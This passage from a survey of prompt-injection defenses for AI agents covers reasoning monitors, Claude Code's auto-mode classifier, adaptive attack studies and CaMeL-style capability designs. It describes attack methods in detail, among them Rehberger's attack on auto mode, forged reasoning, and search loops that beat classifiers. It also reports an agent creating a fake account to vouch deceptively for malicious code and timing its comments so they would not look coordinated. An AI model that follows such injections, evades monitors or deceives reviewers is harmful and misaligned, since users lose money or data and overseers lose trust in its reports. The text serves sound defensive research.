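| Not carried out | 5.3% | 64.5% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that the agent's lists were unfaithful for only 10.9% of instructions. But most of the instructions in the table were neither listed nor carried out, which makes the lists look more accurate than they were. The agent had failed to list 36% of the instructions it did carry out, and a defense that relies on the list needs it to be complete. Some of these omissions may have been harmless, because the table combines the user's instructions with the attacker's.

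### Monitors that read the agent's reasoning

AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's *LlamaFirewall*, uses a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning without changing it. The monitor looks for signs that an injection has compromised the agent or that the agent is no longer pursuing the user's goal. This can catch an attack that a classifier missed, because even if an attacker disguises an instruction to forward the user's mail, the agent may still write in its reasoning that it is about to forward the mail.

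*Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks on Meta's own dataset and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, the whole of LlamaFirewall reduced the average attack success rate across ten models from 17.6% to 1.7%. That result also reflects Meta's injection classifier, so it does not show how much AlignmentCheck contributed. As with classifiers, the false-alarm rate is a problem. If one case in 10,000 carried an attack, AlignmentCheck would raise about 300 false alarms for every true one.

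### Why a truthful declaration can be wrong

Suppose the payment agent reads the bill that openly orders it to disregard its user and send the money elsewhere. If the agent obeys, its reasoning will probably mention the order. IntentGuard would trace the instruction to the file, and AlignmentCheck would have a good chance of detecting that the agent had changed goals.

When only the account number on the bill is false, the agent reasons that the user wants the bill paid, that the bill gives an account number, and that it should pay that account. This is an accurate report of what the agent believes and intends. IntentGuard finds one instruction, to pay the bill, and traces it to the user. AlignmentCheck compares the plan with the user's goal and finds that they match.

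Many injections fall between these two bills. A stranger might add a plausible notice that the supplier has changed banks, or present an extra step as a normal part of paying. An agent that believes the story will describe the step as part of the user's task. Making the agent more honest would not help, because it is already reporting what it believes.

Kang and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks have trouble with IntentGuard because an attacker who wants the model to hide an instruction has to add a second instruction to hide it, which the model should then list too. The argument is reasonable for commands, and the test results support it, but a false statement about a supplier's bank contains no command for the model to list.

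Monitors of reasoning have the further weakness that models can sometimes evade them.

An agent can also make deliberately misleading statements. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. No attacker had deceived the agent, and the institute had switched off safeguards against hacking. Willison describes how the agent created a second account to vouch for the code and used that account to say it had reviewed the code and seen no malware. A summary of its reasoning shows that it planned to post this comment a few minutes after its own reply so that the two would not look coordinated.

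Anyone who relied on the agent's public comments would have been misled, whereas a monitor that read its reasoning could have caught the plan.

### Judging actions without the agent's account

Another kind of check disregards the agent's own account and has a separate model judge its actions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, does this in a permission system called auto mode. Claude Code used to ask users to approve most commands and file changes, and they approved 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve these actions instead of the user.

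The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, after software has removed the agent's explanations and the tools' results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. It removes the tool results because injections arrive in them. If a file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier never reads the file, but it can still block the agent from sending the passwords because the user did not ask for that.

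In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted when it also received the agent's explanations and the tool results. When Anthropic left out the explanations, the tool results and the user's messages, the classifier let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

Some actions, such as reading files and editing files within the project, skip the classifier. For the rest, a quick first stage tends to block, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged. Together they wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out and 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped.

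In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An attacker can exploit the same mistake with a fraudulent bill, because the user did ask for a payment, but not to a stranger.

The two fraudulent bills would also be hard to distinguish with a classifier like this, because in both cases its input would be a request to pay a bill and a tool call that pays an account. It could not check whether the account number came from the bill, and it would not receive the order to disregard the user, which a monitor of the agent's reasoning might have caught. Anthropic acknowledges that removing tool results hides where a value came from. Its classifier is supposed to be strict about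 targets that the agent chose and the user did not name, but applying that rule to a payment agent would also block honest bills.

Auto mode has a second layer for obvious attacks, a separate detector that scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an injection. This layer depends on recognizing the attack. The action classifier can work without recognizing the attack, but only if the resulting action looks harmful or unauthorized.

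In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares auto mode with human review. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also became less careful, with their rejection rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

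Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 injection scenarios, each tried ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it looks, because even without it the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, on average, against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The testers had also optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the system under test.

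### Rehberger's attack on auto mode

Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as wunderwuzzi, described an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. The user asked only for a summary of a web page, but the attacker's code ran on the user's computer.

The attack relied on a series of reasonable decisions. The website made Claude's usual reading tool fail, so Claude fetched the page with a more powerful command-line tool. That led it to an archive of encoded records, which came with a program for decoding them. Claude refused to run a stranger's program and wrote its own. But it ran that program inside the downloaded folder, where the attacker had left a file that Python loaded in place of one of its standard components.

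Rehberger had expected the refusal and used the supplied program as a decoy. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he tested three versions of the attack five times each, and that they succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. Fifteen runs are too few for a precise rate, but they show that the result of zero in 720 did not hold for an attack designed for this system.

The website never told Claude to do anything harmful. After a reader's comment, Willison called this a "confused environment attack" and agreed that it was not a classic prompt injection. The distinction matters little for declarations of intent, because at every step Claude could have truthfully stated that it was trying to read the records to summarize them. Judging the actions did not help either, because decoding a file is harmless, and the danger was in a file that neither the user nor Claude had written.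 In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious process and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company regards it as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and "not a security guarantee". Crosley adds in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative". Anthropic had not commented publicly on the attack when The Next Web covered it. The company had already conceded in its August announcement that auto mode does not eliminate risk. In October, it said it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps.

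Anthropic compares auto mode with users who approve nearly everything, and has good evidence that auto mode is safer than that, whereas Rehberger compares it with running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage whatever the agent decides. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes another attack that ran code through both auto mode and the equivalent feature in OpenAI's Codex.

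### Where declarations help

Declarations work much better when nobody is trying to deceive the agent. Anthropic lists honest mistakes, such as an agent deleting something it wrongly believes is its own, as a separate threat from injection. If the agent states that belief first, a user who knows better can correct it. People seem to read such statements, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Annotations from an honest server also help a client warn the user before a deletion or avoid repeating a payment after a network error.

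A written plan also helps developers find out why an agent went wrong. Anthropic regards monitoring an agent's reasoning as a complement to judging its actions, because reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind actions that look harmless. An investigator could trace a fraud to the altered bill if a log showed which file the agent took the account number from, but the agent would already have sent the money.

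## Tests with attackers who adapt to the defense

Rehberger's attack, built for auto mode, succeeded where attacks optimized against an older model had failed. Many other defenses also fail more often when researchers look for new attacks instead of replaying old ones.

### What an average hides

A static test runs a fixed set of attack texts against a defense and reports how many work. Let *s*(*a*) be the probability that attack text *a* succeeds. With *m* texts, the test estimates their average:

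static success rate = [*s*(*a*₁) + *s*(*a*₂) + … + *s*(*a*ₘ)] / *m*

An attacker needs only one text that works. If *A* is the set of all texts that the attacker could find with the time and money available, the figure that matters for security is:

adaptive success rate = the maximum of *s*(*a*) over all *a* in *A*

The best attack text can succeed far more often than the average one. If one text in a test set of 1,000 always works and the others never do, the static success rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds that text succeeds every time. The test set may also contain no working text, because it usually predates the defense and the developers may have trained the defense on similar examples.

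Repeated tries widen the gap. With independent tries, a 1% chance of success grows to 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%, over 150 tries. For an attacker who learns from each failure, let *p*ᵢ be the chance that try *i* succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. The chance of success within *n* tries is then:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose an attacker's first try has a 1% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the next try's chance by 0.1 percentage points. Over 50 tries, the chance of at least one success is 83%, compared with about 40% if the chance of each try stayed at 1%.

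### Twelve defenses under attack

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions published attacks on 12 defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues). The attacks got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

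All their attacks use the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended system, keeps the ones that score best, and uses the results to change how it proposes the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in four ways. The first used gradients, which show how a small change in each token would affect the model's output. The second trained an attacking model with reinforcement learning. The third used an automated search, and the fourth was a competition among human attackers.

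The search was the main attack used against defenses for agents. A language model reads a selection of earlier attempts and how the agent responded to them, then writes new ones. A second model grades each attempt from 1 to 10, so the search can build on near misses. Software keeps a varied pool of the best attempts, which stops the search from settling too early on one idea. The search could make up to 800 attempts against the defended agent in each scenario.

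The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The static attack is a single template that comes with the benchmark. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google. The query counts exclude scenarios in which the search failed.

| Defense | Static attack success | Search success | Median queries to first success | Clean utility |
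|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The attacker needed about one extra query to get past Spotlighting. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Part of its resistance may therefore come from blocking so much text, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would remain as resistant if it were tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

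An undefended model can look safe in a static test too. The static template never worked against GPT-5 Mini, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who saw only the static result might have concluded that the model needed no further protection.

Defenses that train the model did no better. Static attacks worked 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign for agents, but the search worked 96% of the time. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning beat StruQ in every case, often by imitating a system prompt. Against DataSentinel, the trained attacker got the model to do the wrong task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. Attacks on the two remaining defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, which are meant to stop jailbreaks, succeeded 96% to 100% of the time.

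More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search on 29 combinations of scenario, defense and model. For every combination, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favors the human attackers, because up to several hundred people tried each combination and the search had only one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

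The competition also gives some evidence for MELON. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON evidently made the attackers work harder but did not stop them. Spotlighting showed no such benefit with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the success rate rose from 28.8% without it to 43.7% with it. Spotlighting probably did not help the attackers, since participants differed in skill and in how much effort they put into each challenge.

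These tests gave attackers some advantages that a criminal might lack. The search received each classifier's confidence score, and the researchers did not try to limit computing because they wanted to know whether a defense can be broken at all. They argue that a few days of computing on ordinary hardware is no real barrier. They also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic, so the results of the search do not cover payment agents.

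Seven months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had broken eight defenses, succeeding more than 50% of the time against each, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They used gradients to find strings of tokens that, when added to an injected command, made the agent start the attacker's tool call. To beat a classifier, they alternated between changing a token to make the agent more likely to obey and changing one to make the classifier more likely to pass the text. ProtectAI's classifier caught 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the altered ones against one agent and 10% against the other.

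One of the two agents, built on Llama 3 8B, obeyed only 9% of the original attacks even without a defense. The altered attacks succeeded more than half the time with defenses in place, so altering the attacks had more effect than the defenses did. But Zhan and colleagues used small models and had full access to their parameters, which an attacker does not have for a commercial model. Their results show that the defenses gave only shallow protection, but are weaker evidence of how hard a commercial agent would be to attack.

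### A public competition with hidden hijacks

The security company Gray Swan, with several AI companies and government institutes, ran a three-week competition whose main targets were commercial models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 succeeded. Attackers succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

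In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and then gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. In two others only the reply counted, and in the remaining seven only the action did. In one scenario, a marketing email made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent mail.

This requirement makes the success rates lower than the rates at which attackers gained control. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the check on the reply. Only about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed it. Hiding the attack matters when the user could still undo the damage, as with the email marked as read. If an agent has sent money to a thief, the user may be unable to recover it even when the agent reports the transfer honestly.

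Claude Opus 4.5's results also show the limits of the formula for independent tries. Attackers made about 12,000 attempts on it, or about 320 for each of the 37 scenarios in the main results. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and attempts were spread evenly, attackers would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others, so an average over all attempts understates the risk in the easier scenarios and overstates it in the harder ones.

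Attacks that beat a strong model often worked on weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues replayed a sample of the successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent it was in a simulation and gave it a fake control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

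The rules favored the attackers in some ways. Participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Most of the models ran without their reasoning mode, which may have made them weaker. But each attack had to work within a single turn, so participants could not build up a deception over several emails.

### Attacks with harmless goals

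Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that recent Gemini models and some Claude models now follow fewer than 1% of the attacks from that competition. They wanted to know whether this meant prompt injection was solved.

A model may resist an attack because it respects the instruction hierarchy and ignores any command that arrives in a tool's output. A model that ignores the hierarchy may still refuse to send passwords to a stranger because it recognizes that doing so is harmful, but this resistance fails if the requested action looks innocent.

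Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacker harmless goals. In one of their 100 scenarios, the user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it record blood pressure and heart rate readings. This action is not dangerous, so knowledge of security does not help the model refuse. The only reason to refuse is that the user did not ask for it. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called the right tool with nearly exact arguments.

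Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful result. Kurakin and colleagues cite an example from Glukhov and colleagues in which listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together amount to a ransomware attack.

A swarm of 16 agents, in eight teams of two, carried out the attacks. Each team started with a different strategy, such as one that had worked on an older Gemini model. The agents could test texts on the target, post notes for their teammates, and look up the best texts any team had found. Each agent could make 20 queries, or 320 per scenario for the whole swarm. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt by a swarm run by Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker tested.

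| Target model | Resisted the first 150 queries | Resisted the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models that do well on ordinary capability tests. Gemini 4 Argon is much harder to attack than the others, but a determined attacker still succeeded in about a third of scenarios.

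The attacker's ability made a large difference. When Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the swarm, no attack on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 150 queries in any scenario, so a developer who tested it only with that weaker attacker would have seen it resist them all. Kurakin and colleagues report that the stronger attacker was better at making its tool call look like a step the user's task required, sharing ideas between agents, and rewording requests to avoid suspicion.

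These figures are for the models alone, because the researchers switched off the safety classifiers and other defenses that Google normally runs around Gemini. Deployed products would presumably do better. In a separate test, the researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of those defenses on, using scenarios from AgentDojo. Their method succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries, and an existing open-source attack succeeded in 2.

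That is a far better result than the 3% resistance in the table, but several conditions changed at once. The AgentDojo goals are openly malicious, and the attacker was the weaker GLM-5.3, with fewer queries. The researchers did not run the same swarm with the same budget on both harmless and harmful goals, so it is unclear how much of a model's usual resistance comes from recognizing harm. Most models' low scores suggest that following the hierarchy accounts for less of that resistance than older benchmarks implied.

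### How well frontier models now hold up

Frontier models have nonetheless become much harder to attack since 2024. Fixed attacks from the early benchmarks had largely stopped working on new models by mid-2025, and some newer automated methods also do poorly against them.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested two such methods on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. One uses gradients to find strings of tokens, as Zhan and colleagues did. Because this requires a model's parameters, an attacker has to build the strings on an open model and hope they work on other models. Strings built on Qwen3-4B worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a further test, choosing tokens at random worked about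 as well as following the gradients.

In the other method, one language model writes attacks in ordinary language and revises them after seeing how the target responds. This method succeeded about 45% of the time against Qwen3-4B, but less than 5% of the time against GPT-5. But when Hofer and colleagues ran a version of it four times, at least one attack worked against GPT-5 in 30% of scenarios.

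The small model, Qwen3-4B, often followed text that merely claimed the authority to override its task. GPT-5 mostly ignored such claims but followed text that looked like a normal part of the document or a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, the user had asked the agent to deal with a bill, and the injected text presented the thief's account as ordinary payment details. GPT-5's response flagged the account number's unusual format and included a request for confirmation, but its plan still used the false details. As models get better at resisting open commands, the attacks that still work look more like ordinary fraud, such as a bill with a changed account number.

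*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained to try to stay ahead of real attackers. It learns through self-play, in which attacker and defender models train against each other. GPT-Red may change one tool result or a few files, and it can test attacks on the defending model before it submits a final one. It receives a reward when a valid attack works, while the defenders receive one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Once the defenders learn to resist one type of attack, GPT-Red has to find another.

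OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models. Early in training, GPT-Red wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it discovered forged reasoning, which Ye and colleagues had found independently. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of GPT-Red's forged-reasoning attacks in a chat setting, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. In scenarios from the public competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded. GPT-5.6 also withstood every human-written attack from the competition dataset. On the hardest attacks and types of task that the researchers had kept out of its training, it resisted about 50% to 89% of the time.

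This kind of training answers one criticism in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Nasr and colleagues argued that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalize, and that earlier work on image classifiers had achieved real robustness only by generating new attacks during training. Self-play does that, but the same research found that the protection covered only the kinds of attack used in training. GPT-Red both supplied the training attacks and ran most of the tests. It had also trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so although it could adjust its attacks to GPT-5.6 during the test, an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not try.

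In one of their examples, a user asked for an agenda for a children's sports camp, and a search result included a false instruction about where to send the registration fees. GPT-5.1 copied the attacker's account number into the document, while GPT-5.6 identified the text as an injection and left it out. That is a useful defense, but the injected text also imitated the model's own reasoning, which gave GPT-5.6 something to recognize. The example does not show what GPT-5.6 would do with a normal-looking bill in which only the account number was wrong.

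Google DeepMind tested only Gemini and open-weight models, and OpenAI tested only its own models, so their results do not show whether GPT-5.6 or Gemini 4 Argon is harder to attack. Both are far more robust than the models of 2025, but some attacks still succeed against each.

### The assumptions that failed

The defenses that did well in static tests and badly in adaptive ones relied on some combination of four assumptions.

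Some defenses assume that an attack will look malicious. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested this assumption on agents that browse websites using screenshots. Several defenses stopped nearly all pop-ups that openly stated a harmful task. The researchers then disguised pop-ups as everyday notices, such as a session-expired message, with a button that led to the attacker's page. Most defenses made almost no difference to these, even before the attacker adapted. Across all the defenses, the fixed pop-ups succeeded about 80% of the time on average, compared with about 92% for pop-ups that a language model had revised for each defense.

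The agents ran on a small model, and a frontier model might be harder to fool, but the detectors' difficulty has little to do with the agent's size. After Zhang and colleagues retrained one detector on their pop-ups, it caught all of the fixed ones. It also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other, because a real notice about an expired session looks much like a fake one.

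Many developers also assumed that attacks would stay the same. In Google DeepMind's main results, the swarm started with a fixed list of strategies. When the researchers instead gave it an empty list and let it add each new strategy that worked, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance within 150 queries fell from 34% to 5%. The swarm reused strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios. Criminals can likewise reuse working attacks that other people publish.

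An attacker sometimes gets little more than one try at a particular victim, who may notice a second strange email, but can practice elsewhere first. When OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red first tested many messages on a simulation of the system. It then sent the real agent a message with false metadata that made the message appear to come from an administrator, and the agent cut the price of an item to $0.50. An attacker can also send one text to thousands of people. In Gray Swan's competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

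Some defenses depended on the attacker not knowing about them. When Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, their search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defense. By chance, it had found texts that took effect only when the user's real request was present. When they gave the search a description of MELON, it soon began writing that condition into its texts, and the success rate rose to 95%. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that attackers know how a system works, which is a safe assumption when researchers publish a defense with its code.

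Nasr and colleagues did not attack defenses such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text. In most of their scenarios, the attacker's goal required a tool call that was not in the plan, so no wording could have made the attack succeed.

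## Designs that limit what a deceived model can do

A stranger's text will sometimes deceive a model, so CaMeL and similar designs limit what can happen when it does. The ideas behind them date from the 1970s, when many people shared one computer and its operators had to keep each user's programs away from other users' files.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for protecting shared computers. The best known, least privilege, is that each program should have only the privileges its job requires, to limit the damage from an accident or error.

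Another principle is fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Someone usually reports a mistake in a list of permissions because it blocks their legitimate access, but a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets in people who should stay out, possibly without anyone noticing. An injection classifier works like a list of prohibitions, since it passes any text it does not recognize as an attack.

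Under least privilege, a payment agent might have access to one folder of bills and one bank account, but not to the user's mailbox. An injected instruction to forward the user's mail would then fail. An instruction to pay the wrong account could still succeed, because the agent must be able to make payments.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a similar problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

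The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. It had authority from two sources, the user and its own license, and no way to indicate which one it was using. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some of their applications needed more than two sources of authority.

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants a specific right to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file instead of its name. A user without a token for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

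Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, applied Hardy's term "confused deputy" to prompt injection. For example, a payment agent has the user's authority to spend money but takes the account number from a file that a stranger may have edited. The stranger can't spend the user's money directly, but can change the account number in the file so that the agent uses the user's authority to pay that account.

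In a strict capability system, an agent could not pay an account just because its number appeared on a bill. The agent would also need a token for that payee, which only the user or the bank could issue. A payment to a false account number would therefore fail even if the bill looked ordinary, but so would a payment to a new supplier's real account until the user or the bank issued a token for it.

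### Two models instead of one

Willison's Dual LLM pattern divides the agent's work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

Suppose the user asks to have a bill paid. The privileged model requests the bill's file, and the controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then has the quarantined model find the account number in $VAR1. The controller stores the answer as $VAR2, and the privileged model requests a payment to $VAR2. The controller inserts the actual number when it runs the payment tool.

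If the bill contains an order to forward the user's mail, the order fails because the only model that can send mail never reads the bill. Willison allows one exception to this separation, which is that the controller may pass on an answer it can verify, such as one of a fixed set of categories.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad", mainly because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake could let untrusted text reach the privileged model. The quarantined model's output can also deceive the user, for example by persuading them to paste private data into a website.

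Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out another flaw in the pattern. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then carries out exactly the steps the privileged model planned, but sends the document to the attacker. In the same way, a false account number in a bill becomes $VAR2, and the agent sends the payment to that account.

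The quarantined model can also leak data. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) makes the worst-case assumption that the attacker decides how the quarantined model's answer depends on everything in the query. If a query combines a stranger's email with a private file, the answer may contain the private data, and a later step in the plan may send that answer out.

### How CaMeL works

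*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, published in 2025 by the DeepMind researchers Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, presents CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Unlike Hardy's capabilities, CaMeL's are labels on data that record where the data came from and who may receive it.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes how CaMeL works. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted version of the Python programming language. A custom interpreter then runs the program one step at a time. When a step needs a value from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it in a format the program specifies, such as an email address.

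For each value, the interpreter tracks which other values the program derived it from and labels it accordingly. Before each tool call, it runs a security policy. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each policy is a Python function that examines the call and its arguments, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. After a denial, the system can ask the user whether to go ahead.

The quarantined model does a simpler task than the privileged one, so it can be smaller and may run on the user's own computer. If it does, the company that provides the privileged model never receives the contents of the user's files.

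### Paying a bill with CaMeL

For a request to pay the bill in a file, the privileged model might write a program like this one, with invented function names:

```python
bill = read_file("bill.txt")
details = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the account number and the amount due in [bill]",
    output_schema=PaymentDetails,
)
send_money(recipient=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

The interpreter would label the values as follows:

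| Value | Origin | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| "bill.txt" | The user's request | Yes |
| bill | A file that a stranger may have edited | No |
| details.account | Extracted from the bill | No |
| details.amount | Extracted from the bill | No |

The policy for the payment tool might accept an account only if it came from a trusted source or is already among the user's saved payees:

```python
def send_money_policy(recipient, amount):
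    if is_trusted(recipient) or recipient in saved_payees:
        return Allowed()
    return Denied("New account from untrusted text")
```

Suppose a bill contains an open instruction to disregard the user and pay a different account. The quarantined model may follow the instruction and return that account, but the policy blocks the payment because the account is new and labeled untrusted. The policy blocks payment for the same reason if the bill looks normal except for a false account number. Hiding the attack doesn't help the attacker, because the policy does not examine the bill's wording. An instruction to forward the user's mail fails earlier, because the program has no step that sends mail.

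The policy would also deny payment of an honest bill from a new supplier. If the system then asks the user to approve the payment, someone has to check the account number, perhaps by phoning the supplier. A user who approves a fraudulent bill without checking will pay the thief.

This policy checks only the recipient, so anyone who can edit a bill from a saved supplier can change $90 to $900, and the agent will pay it. An attacker can also replace one saved payee with another. Requiring a trusted amount would prevent overcharging, but the agent would then have to ask before paying any bill, because the amount always comes from the bill. A spending limit or a comparison with earlier bills would be a compromise.

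### What CaMeL's tests and proofs cover

CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), two injections were counted as successful in their evaluation. One occurred in a payment task where the user had told the agent to follow a document, a case that CaMeL's developers exclude from the attacks it should stop. The benchmark counted the other by mistake because the agent had quoted hotel reviews word for word.

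*The LLMbda Calculus* also reports new tests of CaMeL with its policies switched on and off. Without policies, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded when CaMeL used the model MiMo-v2.5. With policies, no attack succeeded, though the agent completed far fewer tasks. Dividing the work between two models evidently gave little protection against that category, so most of the protection came from the policies.

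When no policies were in place, two more attacks succeeded on a task that required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model had written a program that repeatedly took an instruction from the file and ran whichever tool that instruction named. This let the file's author choose the agent's actions, which the separation between the two models should have prevented.

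*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to multi-agent systems and proves that the extended version has control-flow integrity, which roughly means that the agents can take only steps that their programs allow. It also proves that the extended version is secure with respect to a chosen policy, so this guarantee is only as good as the policy.

These properties still allow branch steering, in which untrusted data determines which of several planned steps the agent takes. If a program pays overdue bills immediately and schedules the others, a stranger can trigger an immediate payment by changing the due date. Longer programs give attackers more opportunities to do this. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate ordinary desktop software. Its plans for tasks in the Chrome browser contained an average of about 51 tool calls and 52 branches.

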